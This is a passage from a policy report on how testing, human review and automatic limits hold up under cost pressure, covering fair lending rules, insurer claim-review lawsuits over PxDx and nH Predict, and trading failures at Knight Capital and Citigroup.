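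The change also spares lenders some compliance costs and lawsuits, and supporters regard it as a return to the text of the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) describes the older theories of liability as well-intentioned but often stretched beyond the Act's clear language. The Upstart dispute gives this view some support. After more than three years of work by lawyers and statisticians, nobody could say with confidence how much accuracy the law required Upstart to give up, and the question would have been even harder for a small lender. Relman Colfax and Upstart drew a different conclusion from the dispute and jointly asked regulators for clearer guidance on testing.

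*Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that the traditional focus on equal approval rates and interest rates has held back useful machine learning and new kinds of data. It calls for more attention to whether a model identifies creditworthy people as accurately in one group as in another. Suppose a model approves 90% of the white applicants who would repay but only 75% of the Black applicants who would. A lender could improve its adverse impact ratio by approving more Black applicants at random, but it would still be bad at recognising which of them would repay. Better data might help both the borrowers and the lender, so this kind of test would face less resistance from managers who care about profit. The argument gives little support to dropping discrimination tests altogether.

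The strongest objection to the new rule is that it lowers the legal risk of not testing a machine learning model more than it lowers the risk of testing one. Such a model can find a pattern that disadvantages a group without anyone intending it, and often the only way to notice is to measure the outcomes. If only intentional discrimination is illegal, it is harder to accuse a lender of intending a disparity it never measured. A lender that tests, finds a disparity and keeps the model anyway creates evidence that others could use against it.

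The courts may still restore the old rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask for a temporary block, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second suit in October. If the plaintiffs win, a lender that stops testing now would have few records to defend its models.

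Researchers could compare how much the same lender tests its mortgage models and its personal loan models, before and after July 2026. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, so if liability was the reason lenders tested, testing should fall more for personal loans. If the fall is also larger where personal lenders face more rivals, competition is probably adding to the effect.

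## Human review of automated decisions

A lender with doubts about its credit model can launch it before resolving them and have a person review or approve each decision the model proposes, an arrangement called a human in the loop. This appeals to a firm in a hurry because it avoids a delay and postpones most of the cost. It also reassures directors and supervisors, who expect a trained person to catch mistakes that the testers missed.

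In the earlier model of testing time, the baseline bank tests for 11.9 weeks and launches with a 3.3% risk of serious failure. If it expects reviewers to catch half of the failures that its testers miss, it can cut testing to 7.3 weeks and keep the risk to customers at 3.3%. But if the reviewers stop catching any failures once the system is in use, that risk doubles to 6.7%.

### The cost of a careful review

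A firm pays for most of its testing once, but pays for human review every day, and that cost grows with the number of cases. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 cases a day, 250 days a year, and each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases and costs $50 an hour.

| Time per case | Staff hours a day | Reviewers needed | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 833 | 119 | $10.4m |
| 1 minute | 167 | 24 | $2.1m |
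| 10 seconds | 28 | 4 | $0.35m |

Cutting the review from five minutes to ten seconds saves about $10m a year, and the insurer can still say that a person reviews every decision. By comparison, the baseline bank's 11.9 weeks of testing cost about $6m in total, including the delay.

The time spent reviewing each case can fall without anyone deciding to cut it. If the number of cases doubles and the team stays the same size, a five-minute review shrinks to two and a half minutes. Competition adds to the pressure to shorten reviews, because a five-minute review adds $4.17 to the cost of a case, a ten-second review adds 14 cents, and customers cannot tell which one they got.

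Spending ten seconds on each case is also a poor use of a small review budget. Reviewers could use the same 28 hours to spend five minutes on each of 333 cases, such as those with the most money at stake or those where the model's confidence is lowest.

The European Banking Authority has been meeting national supervisors to make sure that enough people oversee the work banks are handing to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). Its concerns include repetitive back-office tasks, where bank executives hope to cut jobs.

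### Cigna's PxDx

The best-documented disputes about hurried review involve US health insurers. Cigna processed claims with a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The complaint against the company alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*). The plaintiffs said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the doctors had denied thousands of claims without "meaningful medical review".

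In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal employee benefits law. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reported that the company had earlier argued that the plaintiffs had no facts to support their talk of an "illegal scheme".

A very quick review can be harmless when the reviewer has nothing to decide. If a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file will reach the same answer as the software. The rule then needs careful testing before launch, because the doctor's signature adds no protection. Testers could take several hundred claims that the rule would reject, have doctors read the full files, and count how many the plan should have paid.

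In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the surviving claims concern unfair competition and Cigna's duties to plan members, and the judge pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. A firm that promises human review can therefore be sued for not providing it, even if no law sets a minimum time per case.

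The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients usually cannot tell whether a person studied their file, so a failure to review it is hard to challenge.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations about how quickly the doctors worked.

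### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so an insurer that spends less on care generally keeps more of the money.

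The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family paid for almost a year of further care until Lokken died, according to Potter. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to deny care, breaking a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

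According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the report is right, the staff had little freedom to disagree with the tool, however many of them there were.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of human review. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. Only the medical directors can deny care on medical grounds, and UnitedHealth says they assess each patient individually without relying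 on the tool.

This design is sensible in principle, because only a doctor can make the decision that could harm a patient. How well it works depends partly on how many cases reach the doctors. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have 30 minutes per case, or 10 minutes if each coordinator referred three.

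The tool can also affect denials even if no doctor looks at its prediction. UnitedHealth's lawyers acknowledge that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review, but say the coordinators make the final choice. A patient predicted to leave after 17 days may face a review, and a possible denial, sooner than one predicted to stay for 30.

### What Senate investigators found

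For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations analysed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They found that UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

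UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of the process during those years, but the Senate staff did not establish that automation caused the increase in its denial rate. They acknowledged that the denials might reflect human judgement instead. Some insurers relaxed their rules during the pandemic, which could have lowered the rate in 2020, but UnitedHealthcare's rate had also been low in 2019. Company documents and public statements indicated that only human reviewers could issue a final denial.

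Minutes from 2021 show that a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed a model that would approve some requests automatically and send the rest to staff. The model sorted requests partly by how much the company would save by not paying people to review them. Committee members also worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage business. The minutes are direct evidence that the cost of human review influenced decisions about automation.

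An insurer saves far more by denying care than by shortening reviews. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, so the savings from moving one patient from a nursing facility to home care could pay for about 500 reviews. Such an insurer can afford careful reviewers, but it has a reason to prefer reviewers who deny more.

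Competition does not obviously explain the rise in denials, because even an insurer with no rivals would keep the savings from a denied nursing stay. The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers also increased their combined share of members from 32% in 2008 to 58% in 2023, though national share is a crude measure of competition because insurers compete for members locally.

### How many denials were wrong

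The figure most often quoted against nH Predict is a 90% error rate. It comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials, so the figure is almost no evidence of whether the other 998 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

Government inspectors produced a better estimate by examining a sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found, as the Senate staff noted, that 13% of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. The sample covered many insurers and types of care, so denials linked to nH Predict may have been wrong more often. Still, an insurer could check its own reviewers the same way, by having independent doctors reread a random sample of their decisions.

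### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the purpose of the nH Predict tool, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. Those records could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the tool. The magistrate judge did not require the source code and has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

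In August the plaintiffs and UnitedHealth were arguing over a defence that the company wanted to add. The damages the plaintiffs seek include the amount that members overpaid for their plans because of the alleged misconduct, according to *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). If a court accepted that theory, an insurer that secretly replaced its doctors with software might owe money to many members, which would make cutting human review much less attractive.

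Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that answers and directs incoming calls. It expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased and managers had to schedule overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The bank had to admit publicly that it had made a mistake about staffing.

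The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had risen, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). In August it reversed the cuts, apologised, and let the staff choose whether to stay. *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*, in the Cootamundra Herald, quotes a spokesperson as saying the bank "should have been more thorough" in assessing which roles it needed.

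The forecast looks weak even without the rise in calls. If an average call takes ten minutes, including notes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. Calls would have to average about 50 minutes to account for 45 full-time jobs. The bank may have expected other savings too, or some of the roles may have been part-time.

These employees answered calls and did not review the bot's decisions, so the case is only indirect evidence about human review. But customers a bot cannot help need someone to talk to, and a bank that cuts those jobs based on a forecast loses its backup before it knows how well the bot works. The bank could have run the bot for three months, counted the calls that still reached staff, and then decided how many people it needed. The reports do not suggest that the bank was trying to keep up with a competitor.

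### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a bad decision because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Agreeing usually takes one click, while disagreeing may mean writing an explanation and defending it to a manager.

The bias may get worse as the system improves. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case gets through 84 in a seven-hour day. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer sees one or two errors a day and has a reason to stay alert. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer sees one error about every 12 working days and can easily assume that the next case is fine.

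UnitedHealthcare's tests in 2021 show how hard it is to recognise this bias from ordinary results. When clinicians used the automatic approval model described above, they handled cases faster and denied more of them. The company's committee heard that this was because the clinicians had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may be true, but clinicians who simply deferred to the software could have produced the same result, and the tests did not establish which explanation was correct.

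An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take cases for which a panel of doctors had already agreed on the right answer, and randomly split the reviewers into three groups. One group would see a correct recommendation for each case, another would see a wrong one, and the third would see none, to show how well people do alone. If reviewers get 90% of cases right with correct recommendations but only 60% with wrong ones, the software is influencing them even when the file contradicts it.

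Software can also mislead reviewers by choosing what they read. UnitedHealthcare approved a second tool, which points clinicians to the important evidence in a patient's file and cut the average review by six to ten minutes. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the clinician was responsible for verifying the evidence. But a clinician who checks only the highlighted passages will miss any important passage the software left out.

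### Why officials want more than case-by-case review

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned whether human review of individual outputs is an adequate safeguard. They thought it more important for firms to keep overall responsibility for the process (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

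Some failures show up only across many cases. A loan officer who reviews rejections one at a time cannot see that a credit model is turning down too many applicants from one group. The officer's good-faith approval of each decision can then give the firm false confidence in the model.

Firms at the roundtables described earlier told the Bank of England that AI agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. If an agent takes twenty steps to prepare a loan application and skips the check on the applicant's existing debts, a person who sees only the finished summary may not notice. But if the person has to approve all twenty steps, the bank loses much of the time it hoped to save.

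A reviewer who is responsible for the whole process and notices the same mistake in ten cases in a row needs a way to halt the system before it repeats the mistake in thousands more. In a Wolters Kluwer study, 72% of banks lacked such a shut-off for AI models and a process for reporting failures (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits when they worry about gaps in their controls. In September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

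A shut-off is useful only if the firm has another way to do the work. A bank that has dismissed the staff who handled 10,000 cases a day will hesitate to switch the system off, because every case would then have to wait.

### Making human review work

A firm can test whether its reviewers catch errors by adding invented cases with wrong recommendations to their normal workload and counting how many they reject. If reviewers handle 10,000 cases a day at five minutes each, adding 100 invented cases would take about eight more staff hours and raise the cost of review by 1%.

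Planted errors also help a firm estimate how many real ones it misses. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and correctly overturn 90 real decisions a day. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the system makes about 150 errors a day and 60 of them reach customers. Real errors are often subtler, so both numbers are probably higher.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, means little without this test. A rate of 1% could mean the system is excellent or reviewers aren't reading the files. Firms should measure the override rate separately for approvals and denials, because an insurer's staff may question recommended approvals more often than recommended denials. A target that rewards staff for agreeing with the system, like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth, would make the measure useless.

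A time floor prevents reviewers from deciding a case before a minimum period has passed. It would stop them from denying claims in large batches, but a reviewer could still leave a file open while doing something else. The floor should depend on the type of case, since two minutes may be too long for a duplicate bill and far too short for a nursing stay. Planting errors in some files can show whether reviewers are using the extra time.

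Human review doesn't work if the team is too small, so the number of cases a firm automates should depend on how many reviewers it has. An insurer that needs 119 reviewers for 10,000 cases a day but has only 80 can give five minutes each to 6,720 cases. It should hold the other 3,280 until a reviewer is free. The shortage then becomes a visible queue, and customers' complaints about it give managers a reason to hire more reviewers or improve the system.

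Regulators could check whether reviewers have enough time for each case if firms reported how many reviewers they employ and how many cases those reviewers handle. In 2026 two US senators asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for numbers of this kind, including how many of their reviewers are doctors, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Dividing the reviewers' total working hours by the number of requests would give the maximum average time an insurer could have spent on each case. If that came to only a few seconds, the insurer could not use its policy documents to show that the review was careful.

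## Trading algorithms: release tests and automatic limits

A trading algorithm, a program that decides when and how to place orders in a market, can send more than 1,000 orders a second, too many for a person to check each one the way a doctor can check an insurance claim. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 each. At 1,000 orders a second, a firm that takes two minutes to notice will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720m. Trading firms therefore combine tests before launch with pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market.

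### Why delay is expensive in trading

Many trading strategies exploit a price pattern that rivals are also looking for, so the profit shrinks as others find it. If a strategy's profit halves every six months, launching it four weeks late costs the firm about 10% of the strategy's total profit. A bank that plans to replace a document-sorting tool in five years loses about 1.5% of the tool's savings from the same delay.

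Each pre-trade check slows an order slightly. Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. The SEC cited an estimate that this accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. Other brokers refused to offer it because of the risk. The SEC warned that, without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could compel them to start.

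This is one of the clearer official accounts of competition weakening a check in finance. The SEC was predicting what cautious brokers might do and did not report that any had dropped their checks. But the 38% estimate suggests that fast traders had little trouble finding a broker that would.

### From backtest to full release

Developers usually start with a backtest, in which they run the algorithm on past prices to see what it would have earned. If they try 200 useless strategies, about ten will look profitable by luck at the usual 5% significance level. Past prices also don't react to the algorithm's orders. Selling $50m of a rarely traded share would push its price down, but the historical data doesn't include that drop.

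They then run the algorithm in a simulated market to see how it behaves under stress, for example whether it keeps selling during a crash. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some of these firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed real ones, and others did both.

In a conformance test, the firm connects the algorithm to the exchange's system to check that the two work together, for example that an instruction to cancel an order cancels it. The test does not assess whether the trading strategy is any good. Firms told the FCA that the procedure differs a lot between exchanges, so an algorithm that trades on many exchanges needs many such tests.

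Next, the firm places a few small orders in the real market and studies the results. If they look right, it increases the order size or the number of markets in stages. It also needs a rollback plan for returning to the previous version if the new one fails.

The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in stages, with significant scrutiny. Fierce competition on speed evidently did not stop them, perhaps partly because small live trials keep the cost of delay low. A firm trading with its own money also bears most of the loss if its algorithm fails.

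### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker and trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. To let its customers take part, Knight wrote new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

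According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The developers reused Power Peg's on-off switch for the new function. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, so it would keep sending orders if someone switched it on.

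Knight began copying the new code onto the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The staged release revealed little because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August, when they went to all eight servers on the same morning.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

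In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5bn of shares it did not want, and it had sold short another $3.15bn. It lost more than $460m.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg run on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works, and Knight had not tested Power Peg since before 2005.

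Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not set it to stop the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2m in less than a second, and an automatic limit of $100m would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses rose in line with the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7m.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. Some other investors also bought or sold at bad prices, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% during the error while Knight made more than half of all the trades.

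### How much the launch date explains

Knight had 29 days between the programme's approval and its opening, and it began installing the code only five days before the opening. Competition could explain why Knight wanted to launch on 1 August, since a broker that was not ready on the first day might have lost small investors' orders to one that was.

Time pressure explains much less of the failure. Knight left the old code on its servers for nine years and did not retest it in 2005, long before the exchange programme existed. It had no written procedure for installing code on this router, though other groups in the firm had procedures for such work. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the eighth server.

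If that check had taken a second technician an hour and cost $100, it would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of a $460m loss by as little as one in 4.6 million. Knight would have borne nearly all of that loss, so it had a strong financial reason to do the check. This suggests poor management more than a deliberate choice to accept the risk for the sake of speed.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5m after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend drill. It fixed that problem but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Cost pressure may have contributed by keeping spending on controls low over the years, and Knight's technology budgets could help show whether it did.

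### Two Sigma's known weaknesses

In January 2025, the SEC announced settled charges against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, for failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models (SEC, 2025). Two Sigma repaid $165m to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90m in civil penalties. This is the only one of the three trading cases discussed here that concerns quantitative models, since Knight's router followed fixed instructions.

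Two Sigma already knew about the weaknesses in its models, so more testing would not have been enough. The firm needed people with the authority to get the models fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this authority "influence" and treated it as part of effective challenge. Most of the money at risk also belonged to clients, which gives a firm less reason to prevent losses.

The SEC also charged Two Sigma with violating the whistleblower protection rule. Staff are often the only people who know about a flaw in a private trading model, so regulators may depend on them to report it.

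### Citigroup's $444bn order

In May 2024, Britain's two main financial regulators fined Citigroup's London trading arm a total of £61.6m over weak trading controls. The case involved a trader's input error, not AI or a faulty model. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, the trader meant to sell $58m of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444bn of shares.

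The trader checked the total in one field. That field needed a price from an outside data feed, which was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on.

Citigroup's system then showed 711 warnings in a single window, 18 at a time. Some came from hard limits, which a trader cannot override. Most came from soft limits, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. The FCA traced what happened to the order:

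| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still available to trade when cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4bn of shares when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes later. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m. Human monitoring did not stop the order. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

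A hard limit on the total value of the order would have blocked all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a $4bn limit since 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. After the error, it did so in 11 days. Because the fix was so quick, cost is unlikely to explain why London went nine years without it. The bank may have overlooked it among larger projects, since in 2021 it had identified 59 improvements that its trading controls needed.

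The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. Sending an absurdly large order through the whole chain would probably have revealed the missing limit. The fine was the Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the Authority on the case.

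### The US and European rules

Since 2011, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The limits apply to a broker's own trading as well as its customers', and the broker must control them itself, with narrow exceptions. The rule ended "naked access", in which customers' orders reached an exchange without first passing through the broker's checks.

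The SEC accepted that the checks would slow trading and make it more expensive. But every broker has to run them, so a careful broker no longer loses customers to one that skips them. The SEC estimated that an average broker would spend $51,000 to build or upgrade its system and about $47,000 a year to maintain it. The estimated initial cost for all 1,375 brokers was about $70m, less than a sixth of what Knight lost in one morning.

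Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Several firms objected that this was burdensome and unnecessary. The SEC replied that it would lead to more meaningful contact between business and compliance staff.

Certification did not work at Knight. The rule required its chief executive to certify that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012 the chief executive instead certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake, believing that Knight was following the rule. Even a correctly worded certificate would have been unreliable, because Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12m in its first case under the rule.

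European rules cover a firm's pre-launch work in more detail. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The British version, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires a firm to set out clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one.

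RTS 6 also requires a shut-off, often called a kill function, that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. It cannot undo completed trades, so at Knight it would have stopped the losses from growing but left the firm with the shares it had already bought by mistake. RTS 6 does not set a minimum testing period, so a firm in a hurry can still run a short simulation.

### What the FCA found in 2025

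All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls, but their testing was more uneven. Some ran simulations that lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and some had no formal written testing policy. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendors had developed the algorithms. In some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.

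In the review, the FCA also thought that firms' assessments of their own compliance had improved since its previous review in 2018, and that their governance had matured. This is evidence against a general decline in oversight, although the sample of ten firms is small and firms can have good paperwork without testing well. The FCA also asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

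Few firms seem ready to let AI agents trade, judging by the Bank of England's 2026 survey. But older machine-learning models may predict prices or time orders without acting as agents.

### Why hard limits survive cost pressure better

Managers decide how much to test each time they launch an algorithm, and they can cut a twelve-week review to seven weeks without leaving much evidence. A firm builds a hard limit once and can apply it to every algorithm, including those it releases in a hurry. The limit does not delay launches, and it works even if nobody is willing to challenge the head of trading. Supervisors can check it easily by asking the firm to send an oversized order through a test system.

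A limit also works when no one understands the algorithm, so it is especially useful for AI systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from tests.

But limits can weaken too. A blocked order may mean lost business, so traders have a reason to want looser limits. Citigroup traders changed one limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. Another Citigroup control suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, then did not review it for more than two years. A 5% threshold would have reduced the mistaken sales in May 2022.

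Citigroup also lost some controls by accident in January 2021, when it switched off checks that duplicated others and a software bug disabled several more. Nobody noticed until May, when the system sent more than a million orders for one company's shares in about half an hour and the exchange alerted the bank. A firm therefore has to keep testing its automatic limits, although this takes far less work than testing every algorithm.

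Another drawback is that a firm with a good limit has less to lose from a failure, so it may test less. In the baseline example from the earlier model of testing time, if a limit cuts the possible loss from $200m to $50m, testing falls from 11.9 weeks to 2.7 and the risk of failure at launch rises from 3.3% to 13.3%. The expected loss stays at about $6.7m because the firm uses the whole benefit of the limit to launch sooner.

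A tighter limit would still help. If it cut the possible loss to $10m, the firm would not test at all, but even with a 20% risk of failure, the expected loss would be only $2m. The FCA found good limits alongside some weak simulations, which may be because firms test less when they have limits, or because good simulations are harder to build than limits.

### What hard limits miss

Limits stop orders that look abnormal, so they can miss an algorithm that loses a lot of money through normal ones. Suppose a firm blocks any order above $1m, and a flawed algorithm places 500 orders of $200,000 each day, losing an average of 0.05% on each one. It loses $100 an order, $50,000 a day and $12.5m over a year of 250 trading days, and the limit blocks none of the orders. Weaknesses in an investment model, like those at Two Sigma, can cause such losses.

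A limit on total losses would eventually catch this algorithm, but it can fail if the firm measures risk badly. JPMorgan's "London Whale" traders, for example, got back under their limit when a new model halved their reported risk. Limits on size also do not detect market manipulation, which may involve only small orders. The FCA found that some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in their checks after trading than in their tests before release, when they could still have changed the algorithm.

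Firms can also disrupt a market together while each stays within its own limits. If 50 firms use similar models and each sells $20m of the same shares in the same minute, the market has to absorb $1bn of sales, even though no firm has made an error and none can see the total. On 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes before recovering. The SEC cited the fall as an example of how quickly prices can now move.

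Pre-trade controls could make a fall in prices worse. If many firms' algorithms stop trading when a price drops by 5%, the buyers among them leave the market just when sellers need them. A firm might find this danger before launch by simulating other firms' likely reactions, but the simulation would have to be more realistic than some of those the FCA reviewed.

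## Which safeguards hold when costs are cut

A hard limit blocks an oversized order even when a trading firm is in a hurry. Many other safeguards are easier to weaken because they depend on people who are under the same pressure to launch as their colleagues.

A safeguard is more likely to survive cost pressure if it binds all rivals, because a careful firm then loses no business by following it. It also helps if an outsider can verify that a firm complied, since customers usually can't. If a failure would penalize a named person or reduce the firm's own capital, someone in the firm has a reason to prevent it. A rule that managers can waive is weakest just before a deadline, when they are most tempted to skip tests.

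The table applies these four tests to the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Does it bind all rivals? | Can an outsider verify it? | Who bears the cost of failure? | Can a manager waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval of a bank's capital model | Yes, if they use their own models | Yes, the supervisor sees test results first | The bank, which falls back on a standard formula | No |
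| Capital penalty for failed backtests | Yes, if they use their own models | Yes, by comparing daily losses with forecasts | The bank's capital | No, and missing data count as a failure |
| Hard limits on orders | Yes, for brokers with market access | Yes, with an oversized test order | Mostly the firm | No, but staff can loosen the limit beforehand |
| Chief executive's certificate | Yes, for the same brokers | Poorly, as Knight's faulty certificate showed | Usually the firm | No, but the executive can sign without checking |
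| Personal accountability of senior managers | Yes, within Britain | Usually only after a failure | A named manager | No, but the manager judges how much testing is reasonable |
| US guidance on model risk | No, it is not binding and omits generative AI | Partly, when examiners ask | The firm | Yes, for "an urgent business need" |
| Human review of decisions | Rarely | Only with data on review times or planted errors | Often the customer | Yes, by shortening reviews |
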